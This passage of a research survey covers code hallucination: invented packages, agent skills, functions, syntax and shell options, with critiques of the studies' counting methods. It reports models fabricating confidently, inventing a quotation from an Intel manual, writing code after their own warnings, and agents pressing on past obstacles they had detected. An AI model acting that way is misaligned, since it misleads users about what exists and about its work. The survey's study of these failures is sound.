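The Ember names also show how hard it is to decide what counts as invented. Ember provides `@ember/service` as a module inside its main package, not as a separate package on npm. A model that tells the user to install `@ember/service` is therefore wrong, but code that only imports it in an Ember program may be correct.

In a clearer example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was writing code to collect performance data from a program. It loaded a nonexistent package, `@opentelemetry/auto`, alongside the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

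### Errors in the counts

Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6–6.1% and a list of 127 shared names. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
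| No registry would accept the name | 44 |
| Status could not be established | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

The largest error came from import names. A Python programmer installs the package PyYAML but writes `import yaml` to use it. Treating `yaml` as a package name can therefore lead to correct code being counted as a hallucination. Churilov now uses a public table that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages.

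Old copies of a registry also make newer packages look invented. Churilov originally compared names from April 2026 with lists from 2025, which lacked packages published in between. He later checked 2,464 names against the live registries and found that 161 belonged to packages that had existed before a model named them. Another 25, about 1%, were real by November but still count as invented because somebody registered them only after a model had produced them.

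Standard-library modules, such as Python's `os`, `math` and `json`, are a third source of error. They come with the language and are not on PyPI, so a simple comparison with that registry marks them as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* measured the effect on eight small open models. With ordinary settings, counting these modules as errors raised the average Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. The difference reached 9.4 percentage points when the models reviewed their own answers.

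This error affects some studies more than others. Churilov looked for standard-library modules among his original candidates and found none. He had used the name lists published by Spracklen and colleagues, which suggests that the error may not affect their figures much either.

A registry check can also miss a wrong package if its name is real. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a programmer extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`, but a model might recommend `pip install tabula`, which installs an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Schipper also looked up four names that an August 2026 paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. A low rate of invention therefore does not mean that the recommended packages are the right ones.

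### Other languages and model sizes

Small models invent packages far more often than the leading ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* tested eight open models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. When the models were asked to recommend packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, their mention-level rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Within each of three families, the larger model's rate was about 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's. People often choose small models because they can run them on their own computers, so rates like those of 2024 remain relevant.

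The same paper cites Krishna and colleagues, who reported in January 2025 that rates depend on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the prompt is, and that larger models generally invent less. In Churilov's results, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 by both measures, although it is the smaller and cheaper of the two Anthropic models. He has no explanation for this.

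A study of Rust, whose packages are called crates, appears to contradict the pattern more strongly. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three families of open models on 2,794 programming tasks. Of the 48,494 crate names in the code they generated, 22.2% did not match a real crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 16.2%, and Claude 4 Opus worst, at 26.9%. Model size made almost no difference. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters had a rate of 20.4%, and one 64 times larger had 20.1%.

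Much of this is probably due to how the study counted. Zheng and colleagues found that 45% of the supposedly invented packages were names from inside real software, mostly Rust's standard library. The most common was `thread`. A Rust program can correctly call `thread::spawn` after declaring `use std::thread`, but a count that treats the first word of the call as a crate (a Rust package) will report an error. If the declaration is missing, the program has an ordinary bug, but the model still hasn't invented a package. Without these names, the rate would be about 12%.

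Other entries look like faults in the text processing. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust types with a `t` in front, such as `trefcell` for `RefCell` and `thashset` for `HashSet`. The extra letter may be left over from a tab character. Such errors would affect large and small models alike, which could explain why their rates are so similar. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, which asked directly for lists of Rust packages, found a large effect of size. The rate for Qwen 2.5 was 63.1% with 1.5 billion parameters and 33.7% with 3 billion. The Rust study is therefore weak evidence that size does not matter, or that GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus invent a quarter of the crates they use.

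### Invented skills for agents

Models also invent skills, a kind of software that barely existed before December 2025. A skill is a small set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do one task. Users can download skills from public registries, and many ask the agent which one to install. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often the recommended skill is real.

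The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts from the descriptions of popular skills, so each had a correct answer. Another 5,000 came from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News, many of which had no matching skill. They tested four models used directly and eight agents on these prompts. They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it on the registries or in a GitHub search.

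Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names it gave were invented. The average was 29.4% on prompts with a known answer and 43.1% on the forum questions. These rates are not comparable with those for packages because they count each name once. A popular real skill therefore counts no more than an invented one that appeared once, which tends to raise the rate.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its counts of invented names for the 12 systems add up to 18,338, but elsewhere it gives a total of 5,669 distinct names, of which only 410 came from more than one system. Even if all 12 systems had produced each of those 410, the sum could not exceed about 10,200. Perhaps the larger figures come from an earlier stage of checking, in which case the published rates are too high.

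For a skill called `monitoring-cpu-usage`, the model GLM-4.5 suggested `cpu-performance-monitor` and `cpu-performance-analyzer`. Both names suit the task, but the model made them up, much as models do with packages. Web search often did not help, because a search for a phrase such as `file-system-operations` returns many results, none of which show that a skill of that name exists.

Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each and counted how often the most common invented package name for each prompt appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, while open models gave it in only 1.5 to 2. The researchers picked each name after the runs, so these figures are somewhat higher than they would be for a name picked in advance.

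The prompts told the systems to return an empty list, rather than guess, if they were unsure of a name or could not verify it. The systems often did so, but still gave many invented names. Since every prompt included such an instruction, the study cannot show how many more invented names there would have been without it.

The software around a model can greatly affect the result. Used directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned no skill for 26.6% of the prompts and gave 2,982 distinct invented names. Inside Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the same model returned no skill for 90.9% of the prompts and gave only 81 distinct invented names. Still, 34.6% of the distinct names it gave in Claude Code were invented, compared with 49.4% when it was used directly.

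## Invented functions, parameters, syntax and command options

A chatbot can name a real package but invent functions or parameters for it. These errors are harder to count than invented packages because no registry lists every function, parameter and keyword. Researchers have to check the documentation for the right version of the software, or run the code. Many studies report only how often the code fails, without separating these errors from other causes.

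### Functions that changed after training

Libraries continue to add, change and remove functions after a model's training data ends. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 such changes from popular Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, in versions released after December 2023. The changes covered 45 functions that the developers had removed or advised against using; 128 with a new name, different parameters or a different return value; and 97 new functions. The models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families, all old by the standards of late 2026.

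The models had to write a short working example of each updated function, or of the recommended replacement if the function was gone. Some prompts contained only a brief description of the change, while others added the documentation. The researchers counted how many examples used the right function at all (the adoption rate). They then ran those examples in the right version of the library and counted how many finished without an error (the executable rate).

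| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Executable rate | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Documentation raised the executable rate by 23.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 56%. Ashik and colleagues give the relative gain as 55.96% in their results and 57.42% in their discussion, but only the first matches their averages. The executable rate understates the benefit because it leaves out examples that ignored the update. Multiplying the two averages suggests that the share of all examples that used the right function and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

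Ashik and colleagues conclude that documentation mattered more than model size or reasoning prompts. Larger models adopted the updates more often, but their code did not always run more often. Asking models to reason before writing and to check their code afterwards raised the executable rate from 66.4% to 73.9%. This comparison slightly favours documentation, because the reasoning prompts were added after documentation had already removed many of the easier failures. However, on functions with changed names, parameters or return values, documentation lowered GPT-4o mini's executable rate from 77.7% to 70.2% and CodeLlama 13B's from 41.9% to 14.3%.

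The instruction to check the code, a direct test of prompt wording, told models to verify, among other things, that they had used no "unsupported or invented arguments", and to rewrite the code if they had. Even with this instruction and the documentation, 781 of the 2,970 examples used the right function but failed to run. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures by cause. It attributed 26.6% of them (about 7% of all examples) to wrong parameters and 16% (about 4% of all examples) to invented behaviour, such as calling a method that the returned object does not have. The wrong-parameter category includes invented parameters as well as real ones that were missing, in the wrong order or of the wrong type.

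In one of these failures, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new integration function, `cubature`, with the option `rule='genz-malek'`. SciPy has no rule by that name, but it has one called `genz-malik`.

Models sometimes invented a whole function instead of using a new one. This happened in 63% of the cases where a model failed to adopt a new function, but by the study's own figures that is only 12 cases out of 19. Across all kinds of change, models more often ignored the update. For example, when the researchers asked for NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. This isn't a hallucination, because `unique` exists and does much the same job.

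The models did worse with functions that had changed than with new ones. When the prompt included documentation, 58% of their code ran for changed functions, compared with 64% for new ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of the old version competes with the documentation in the prompt.

### Inventions around a real call

Migrating code means replacing an old function with its newer equivalent, which often needs different setup. Models can invent that setup even when they choose the right function. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android. The old method `setAudioStreamType` took a single number, but its replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an object that the program must first assemble with a helper called a builder. A model called the right replacement but gave the builder a constant that does not exist, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`,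 and called a method that the builder does not have, `setStreamType`. Both invented names look like blends of the old vocabulary and the new.

The study tested two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, on 51 Android migrations. Each prompt named the new function, so neither model had to work out which one to use. Qwen2.5 got 32 migrations wrong, and 26 of those answers (about half of all 51) contained an invention. Codestral got 36 wrong, and 21 of those (about two-fifths of all 51) contained an invention. The rates would probably be lower for everyday migrations, because the study favoured cases that require new objects over simple renames.

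Most of the code in a faulty migration can be correct, so a high similarity score doesn't rule out inventions. On CodeBLEU, a common measure of how closely generated code matches a correct solution, scores run from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5's median was 0.84 for migrations with inventions and 0.83 for those without. Checking with a second model was also unreliable. When GPT-5-mini looked for inventions in Codestral's migrations, only half of the items it reported were actually invented.

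### Answers to technical questions

Programmers also ask chatbots about code they already have. The answer may be an explanation with nothing to run, so a false statement produces no error message. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 such questions taken from discussions of proposed code changes on GitHub, five each about Java, Python and C++. One is whether it matters that a C++ program looks up a value with `at` instead of square brackets. It can, because square brackets may add a new entry if the value is missing.

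Three of the researchers graded the answers by hand, with separate penalties for false information and for omissions. The 20 models, nearly all from 2025, hallucinated on 58.3% of the questions on average. Grok 4 hallucinated on the fewest questions, with six. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on ten, although it was among the best models overall. Several models that hallucinated on few questions still scored low overall because they left out relevant information.

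Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is very small. With only 15 questions, each one changes a model's hallucination rate by almost 7 percentage points. If a model hallucinates on 9 of them, its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The rate also includes false statements about what a project's own code does, so it does not measure invented functions alone.

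A larger benchmark, *HALLUHARD* by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), has 200 coding questions about Python, the statistics language R, and two less common general-purpose languages, Scala and Elixir. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, which gave 600 answers per tested model. GPT-5-mini, with web search, marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a nonexistent package or version, an import that a package does not provide, or an invented function or argument.

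These are the percentages of answers with at least one such invention for some of the models, without web search:

| Model | All coding answers | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 32.2 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 50.3 | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
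| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 67.8 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 82.7 |

These rates are much higher than the 2–3% of answers in which Churilov found an invented package. Fan and colleagues counted several kinds of invention and set out to write hard questions. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for servers to pass information to one another. If fewer than five exist, a model can complete the list only by inventing the rest.

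Python had the lowest hallucination rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. This fits the idea that models invent less about software they have seen more often. But models scored lowest on Python in RubberDuckBench, which has only five questions per language, so the choice of questions could easily explain that result.

Reasoning and web search did not consistently reduce hallucination. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate in coding from 36.8% to 32.2% but raised its Python rate from 22.7% to 30.0%. Web search halved the overall rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, to 15.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly, to 29.0%.

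Invented function calls were more common than invented imports or install commands. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because names appear widely on the web, whereas the details of how a function behaves may appear only in its documentation. In their separate experiment on artworks and research papers, models were more likely to make up answers about obscure real items and more likely to decline when the item was fictitious. If this also holds for software, models could be more likely to make up details about a little-known function in a real library than about a library that does not exist. But 16 of 17 models accepted the fictitious package dotenv-vault-lite, so models do not reliably recognise invented software.

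### Little-used libraries

Inventions can persist when a library is unfamiliar. In a smaller study, *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model wrote programs with XLB, a specialized library for simulating fluids, and kept importing `PeriodicBC` from a file that does not define it. The researchers added the rule "You cannot import PeriodicBC from src/boundary_conditions.py", but this didn't stop the error.

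Other rules in the same study did prevent mistakes. The model also misused a real variable, `omega`. Two rules about it failed, but renaming the variable `freq_val` solved the problem. The researchers suspected that the model was repeating a pattern from other code it had seen, in which programs do not set `omega` explicitly.

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a program that switches off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use the Vehicle Signal Specification, a standard set of names for the parts and states of a vehicle. When the prompt contained only the task, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signal names.

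Pavel and colleagues then put a list of 20 real signals in the prompt, and the models stopped inventing signals. However, they chose the wrong signal, `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.System.Mode` instead of `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`. They also kept inventing names in the programming library, such as `SDVClient`, because the list covered only signals. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 succeeded only when the prompt also included an outline of the program with the correct imports and the researchers gave them the error messages. Codex never succeeded. This was a single task, but it illustrates that a list prevents models from inventing only the kinds of names it covers.

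### Syntax from more familiar languages

Some programming languages have far more public code for a model to learn from than others. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated the same 227 difficult programming tasks into nine languages. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen3 32B. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, are so new that the models had seen almost no code in them.

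| Languages | Public GitHub projects, July 2025 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 21.5 million and 18.7 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900 and 400 | 0–1% |

The models could evidently solve many of these problems, but not in a language they hadn't learned. The results do not show how many failures involved invented syntax, because programs with faulty logic also count as unsolved. Newer models may do better, since both languages have gained users. Training on the small amount of available code helped. With the best method, Giagnorio and colleagues got models to solve more than 25% of the tasks.

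A familiar name can mean something different in another language. MoonBit's `Array` corresponds to a Python list, while its `FixedArray` corresponds to a Python array. A model that uses `Array` in its usual sense therefore writes a valid name but gets the wrong kind of object.

A model can also carry over an operator. Binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, repeatedly computes the middle of a range. These two expressions show the difference between a Python habit and WhyML, a language for writing programs whose correctness a computer can prove:

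| | Middle of the range |
|---|---|
| With Python's division operator | `(low + high) / 2` |
| Usual form in WhyML | `div (low + high) 2` |

*TrustedCode* (2026) reports that a model mistakenly used Python's `/` in a WhyML binary search. Misunderstood syntax caused roughly 30% of the problems in the WhyML programs the study examined.

WhyML's tool, Why3, can detect such errors, but the model's corrections were not always right. In a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it first wrote the remainder operator incorrectly. It then tried the wrong division module and repeated that error before it found a solution. The study attributes this partly to Why3's error messages, which gave the model too little context.

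### A rare language with good documentation

FORM is a language that physicists use to manipulate very long algebraic expressions. It dates from 1984 and has a manual but little public code. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested open models with up to 756 billion parameters. On 100 tasks that described a calculation in plain English, none of the models produced a program that ran when the prompt contained no documentation.

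Adding a 6,000-character syntax guide to the prompt considerably raised the share of programs that ran without errors. With the guide, the best general model, GLM-5.3, reached 65%, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from zero to 34%. Qwen3-8B reached 83% without the guide after Chargeishvili trained it on 4,633 examples, most of them programs he tested by running them in FORM.

On another set of FORM tasks, which depended less on the language's peculiarities, three large models solved between 7 and 9 of 22 problems without the guide. They could apparently use parts of the language, but not enough to write it reliably.

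FORM has no built-in functions for derivatives, integrals or determinants, although a programmer who knows other algebra software would expect them. Chargeishvili lists `diff_`, `Int` and `det` as functions that do not exist. He also had to give this information to the model that graded some of the answers, so that it would not give credit for invented functions. A second model may make the same mistakes about a language as the first.

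Programs that ran were often wrong. On 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial, 24 of GLM-5.3's programs ran but only 8 gave the right result. One trap is the line `Local F = F + ...`, which a Python programmer would expect to add to `F` each time a loop repeats. In FORM it replaces `F` unless the instruction `.sort` comes between the repetitions. The syntax is valid, so FORM reports no error, and the program can print the wrong total.

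In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across 18 domain-specific languages, each designed for one field, such as Verilog for circuits, Terraform's language for cloud services, and SMILES for molecules. On average, 31.4% of the outputs passed the language's syntax check but only 11.6% were correct, so nearly two-thirds of the programs that passed were still wrong.

Differences between the languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and differences between the seven models for only 8%. Five of the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. Zhou and colleagues examined four characteristics and found that failure was most strongly linked to the amount of specialist knowledge a language requires. Changing the prompt helped much more in some languages than in others.

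### Commands and addresses

A shell command runs a program, usually with options (also called flags) that change what it does. Models can invent the program, the option or the value that follows it. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), 35.9% of one model's commands were invalid, some because they contained nonexistent parameters. That figure is an upper limit on the rate of invention, since it includes commands that were invalid for other reasons. Dasu and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which the user's request already contained fictional build flags.

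Commands that install software can contain invented addresses. In the language Go, a package's name usually includes the address where its code is stored, for example `github.com/user/project`, and sometimes a folder within that project. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the Go packages named in shell commands by ordinary models and by versions compressed to need less memory. More than half of the github.com addresses the models generated did not exist. The models had learned that Go packages are often on GitHub, but not which projects are there. They also had trouble with folder names.

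An invented Go address carries much the same danger as an invented package on npm or PyPI, because someone can create a GitHub project at an address no one has claimed. In one case, a model wrote what appeared to be a placeholder for the user's own package name, but the address existed. Anyone who ran the command without changing it could have downloaded whatever was there.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests which invalid commands a simple check can detect. Althoubi collected 1,986 valid commands for 482 programs and made 7,944 invalid versions, split equally among four types of error: a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, a nonexistent long option such as `--example`, and a nonexistent short option such as `-x`.

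Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught every error of the first two types and rejected no valid commands, but it caught none of the invented options. Half of all errors therefore got through. That share is a result of how Althoubi built the test, so it can't be used to estimate how often models make each kind of mistake.

Finding an invented option requires comparing the command with the program's help text. This extra check caught 91.6% of the nonexistent options but wrongly rejected 10% of the valid commands. Help texts are often incomplete. For example, the search program grep accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a program that reads grep's help text may miss this option and treat it as invented.

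### What parsers and compilers miss

A parser checks whether code has a valid form, and a compiler usually also checks whether the names in it exist. The table shows when ordinary tools would detect some typical errors:

| Error | Example | When it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Operator not available in the language | `/` for whole numbers in basic WhyML | Before the program runs |
| Invented method or constant in a compiled language | `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` on Android | Before the program runs |
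| Invented function in Python | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | When the program reaches that line |
| Real syntax used where it cannot work | `async for line in file:` | Usually when the program reaches that line |
| Invented value for a real option | `rule='genz-malek'` | When the program calls the function |
| Familiar syntax with another meaning | `Local F = F + ...` in FORM | Only if someone notices the wrong result |

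*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* gives the function `np.linear_regression` and an `async for` loop over a file as examples of hallucinated code. Python has `async for`, which handles data that arrives over time, but ordinary files do not support it. Inside an `async def` function, the loop parses but fails when it runs. Anywhere else, Python rejects it immediately as a syntax error.

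Most programs reject a long option they do not recognise. They are more likely to accept a wrong short option, because many programs let users combine short options, so that `-rn` means `-r` and `-n`. For example, `grep --color error log.txt` highlights matches in colour. If a model writes `-color` with one hyphen, grep reads it as the separate options c, o, l, o and r, all of which exist, and prints only the name of the file instead of the highlighted lines. Althoubi's invalid commands include no errors of this form, and the version of his check with the fewest false alarms accepts such options.

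Compiler flags can also fail silently. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, reports an error for most unrecognized flags. But it normally accepts an unrecognized flag that begins with `-Wno-`, the prefix for turning off a warning, and reports it only if the compilation produces another error or warning. Such an invented flag can stay in a project for years without doing anything. There seem to be no good measurements of how often models invent compiler flags.

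Configuration files carry a similar risk. JSON, a common format for settings, allows any key as long as the punctuation is correct, so a JSON parser accepts invented settings. Some tools check the keys against a list of permitted settings. For example, Terraform's `validate` command, which Zhou and colleagues used as part of their syntax check, rejects a setting that the relevant cloud service does not offer. Many other programs ignore keys they do not recognise. If a model invents a setting to turn on encryption, such a program will start normally and leave the data unencrypted.

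## Requests for things that do not exist, and how their wording changes the answer

Most of the studies described so far used tasks that real software could solve. But a programmer may misremember a name, or copy one from an unreliable source, and ask for something that does not exist. Dasu and colleagues built their September 2026 benchmark from such requests and from others that no program could satisfy. A good reply points out the problem instead of supplying code.

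### How the benchmark works

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests by hand, in Python, JavaScript, Java, C++, Go and Rust. Each comes with a note, hidden from the model, that explains what is wrong with it. There are three groups:

| Group | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | Guarantee that computers on a network agree, even if messages can take any length of time and one computer crashes | A theorem rules it out |
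| Plausible nonexistent names | Use the npm package `express-fastrouter` to speed up a web application | Nobody has published the package |
| Typos, transplants and open tasks | Use a Python package whose name is a misspelling of `requests` | The name needs correcting |

Another 91 requests are solvable controls, most of which differ only slightly from an impossible request. The control for the first example allows the computers to give up on late messages, which is how real systems solve the problem. A model that refused every request would fail the controls.

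Seventeen open models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every request once, producing 6,137 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies with access to the explanatory notes. To check its judgments, one of the researchers labelled 138 replies by hand and agreed with it on 94% of them. The researcher first labelled the replies without seeing the model's judgments but then re-examined every disagreement, which may have raised the agreement rate. In the final comparison, the judge missed three hallucinations and wrongly flagged five replies, so its errors probably had little effect on the overall hallucination rate.

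### Larger models and nonexistent names

Across all 17 models, 54% of the replies to the 270 requests contained hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were correct answers, such as code with the misspelling corrected. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, 23%, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 90%. Only one of the 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a refusal, so the models' refusals were almost always justified.

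The 54% average combines very different results. Calculated from the published rates, the models hallucinated on about 72% of the requests with nonexistent names, 52% of the theoretical impossibilities and 17% of the third group. Size made more difference to some requests than to others:

| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | npm packages and Rust crates only |
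|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks and papers often discuss famous impossibility results, so a model can learn them like any other fact. Hardly any text mentions that a particular package does not exist.

The improvement on nonexistent names between the second and third rows comes almost entirely from MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated on 31% of those requests. Without it, the largest models would average about 69% overall and about 94% on npm packages and Rust crates, the latter slightly worse than the medium-sized models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm packages and crates. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, accepted nonexistent names at almost the same rate (79% for the 20-billion-parameter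 version and 80% for the 120-billion-parameter version).

Size may not explain all of the improvement on theoretical impossibilities either. The five largest models are also newer, dating from 2025 and 2026, while the four smallest date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also ran every model up to 32 billion parameters with compressed weights, which can make a model less accurate, and ran the larger ones at full precision. But compression doesn't seem to have been decisive, because Gemma 4 31B, which was compressed, hallucinated on 29% of all requests, a lower rate than three of the five largest models.

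MiniMax-M3 did better, but it reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 requests it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without producing an answer. Eight of those requests were solvable. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold, 23 of the 28 attempts finished, but the other five still produced no answer. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee better results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the 270 requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which answers without a reasoning phase, did so on 37%.

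### Convincing names and misspelled ones

The hallucination rate also depended on where the nonexistent software was supposed to come from:

| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package on PyPI | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

These rates are based on few requests. Only 12 were for npm, and a different dozen names might have given a noticeably different result. Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%. For 33 of the 270 requests, including ten of the 12 for npm, at least 16 of the 17 models answered as if the requested item existed.

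By contrast, models hallucinated on only 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with ones that look ordinary. The misspellings are weak evidence for this because the correct reply to a typo is usually code that uses the real package. A model can produce that code without detecting anything suspicious, since the correct spelling is far more common in its training text. When the package doesn't exist, there is no correct spelling to use instead, so the model has to detect that the package is missing.

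### Warnings followed by code

Confident fabrications, which carried no caveat, made up 66% of the hallucinations. Another 13% solved a different problem without saying so. Only 19% were hedged compliance, in which the chatbot gave a warning and then wrote the code anyway.

The unqualified answers could be very detailed. One request was for help using `-Zsecure-runtime`, a fictional option for Rust's compiler. gpt-oss 120B wrote that the option was still unstable and required a preview version of the compiler, then gave installation commands and a table of symptoms and fixes. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

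Models that hallucinated less often were more likely to give a warning when they did. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates included one in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with only 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. If the models had stopped after every warning, the overall hallucination rate would have fallen from 54% to about 44%. An instruction that made models stop after the warnings they already give, but did not help them detect more problems, could achieve roughly the same reduction.

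*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in coding agents running on eight leading models. When a task could not be finished without outside help, the agent found enough evidence of the obstacle in nearly every run, but a third of the runs still continued until the budget ran out.

Factual hallucinations, in which only the claims about the code are false, occurred both with and without warnings. They accounted for 43% of all hallucinations and 80% of those about theoretical impossibilities. In reply to one impossible request, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual to support a false claim about how processors store data, and wrote a program that relied on that claim.

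Even among hallucinations about nonexistent names, 18% were factual. In these, the model wrote ordinary code using real software and attached the fictional name to it, so a tool that looks up every package in the code would find no errors.

### Routine work and open questions

Dasu and colleagues gave each request one of ten phrasings. The request for `express-fastrouter`, for example, asked for a short example "for our internal docs". As a casual question it would have begun with "Quick question, how do I". The phrasings had these hallucination rates:

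| Phrasing | Requests | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% |
| Part of modernizing a service | 26 | 63% |
| "Here's a task", then an order to write it | 31 | 61% |
| Bare instruction | 30 | 58% |
| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline" | 24 | 52% |
| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 50% |
| "How can I", asking for a minimal example | 21 | 49% |
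| Casual question | 30 | 44% |
| Question from someone learning the language | 32 | 43% |

The researchers suggest that models hallucinate more when a task sounds like work somebody has already approved. Prompts with deadlines or instructions from a boss rank in the middle of the table, so pressure seems to matter less. If this explanation is correct, a coding assistant that automatically turns tickets from a project's task list into prompts would be more likely to hallucinate than a chatbot answering a person's questions.

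The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each request had only one phrasing, so the gap of 21 percentage points comes from comparing 23 requests with 62 different ones. Dasu and colleagues describe this analysis as observational. They assigned the phrasings more or less at random, so a systematic bias is unlikely, but the requests given the documentation phrasing could have been harder by chance.

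The 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 to 34 points. This understates the uncertainty because it compares phrasings from opposite ends of the table. Judging by the intervals published for the individual phrasings, the highest and lowest of ten groups this size would typically differ by about 17 points even if phrasing had no effect.

The researchers partly addressed this problem by subtracting the average rate for each of the benchmark's 24 categories. The order of the phrasings stayed the same, so the documentation phrasing did not have the worst result merely because it had more npm packages. But requests within a category can also differ in difficulty. Testing all 270 requests in all ten phrasings would show the effect of phrasing much more clearly.

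*Verification Trap* (2026) made this kind of direct comparison for a different change in wording, testing coding tasks with and without a false premise. The false premise lowered the share of programs that were correct at the first attempt in every combination of model and benchmark tested. Generating 64 programs and choosing the one ranked highest did not remove the effect. The models that checked the programs also wrote far fewer tests able to expose a mistake when the added text was a false premise than when it was irrelevant. This is firmer evidence that a few extra words can cause a model to make mistakes, but a false premise changes the content of a request as well as its tone.

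Even if the 21-point gap is real, wording a request as a question only partly solves the problem, since models still hallucinated on 43–44% of requests phrased as casual or learners' questions. None of the ten phrasings included permission to decline or a request to check that the thing existed. Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a task is feasible before asking for the code, but they did not test this.

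### Planted names and everyday rates

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish induced hallucinations, where a model accepts a fictional package from a user, from natural ones, where the model invents the name itself. They tested 11 models from 2024 in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and found that induced hallucinations were nearly twice as common as natural ones. They caution that they made far fewer attempts to induce hallucinations, and they don't give the two rates separately.

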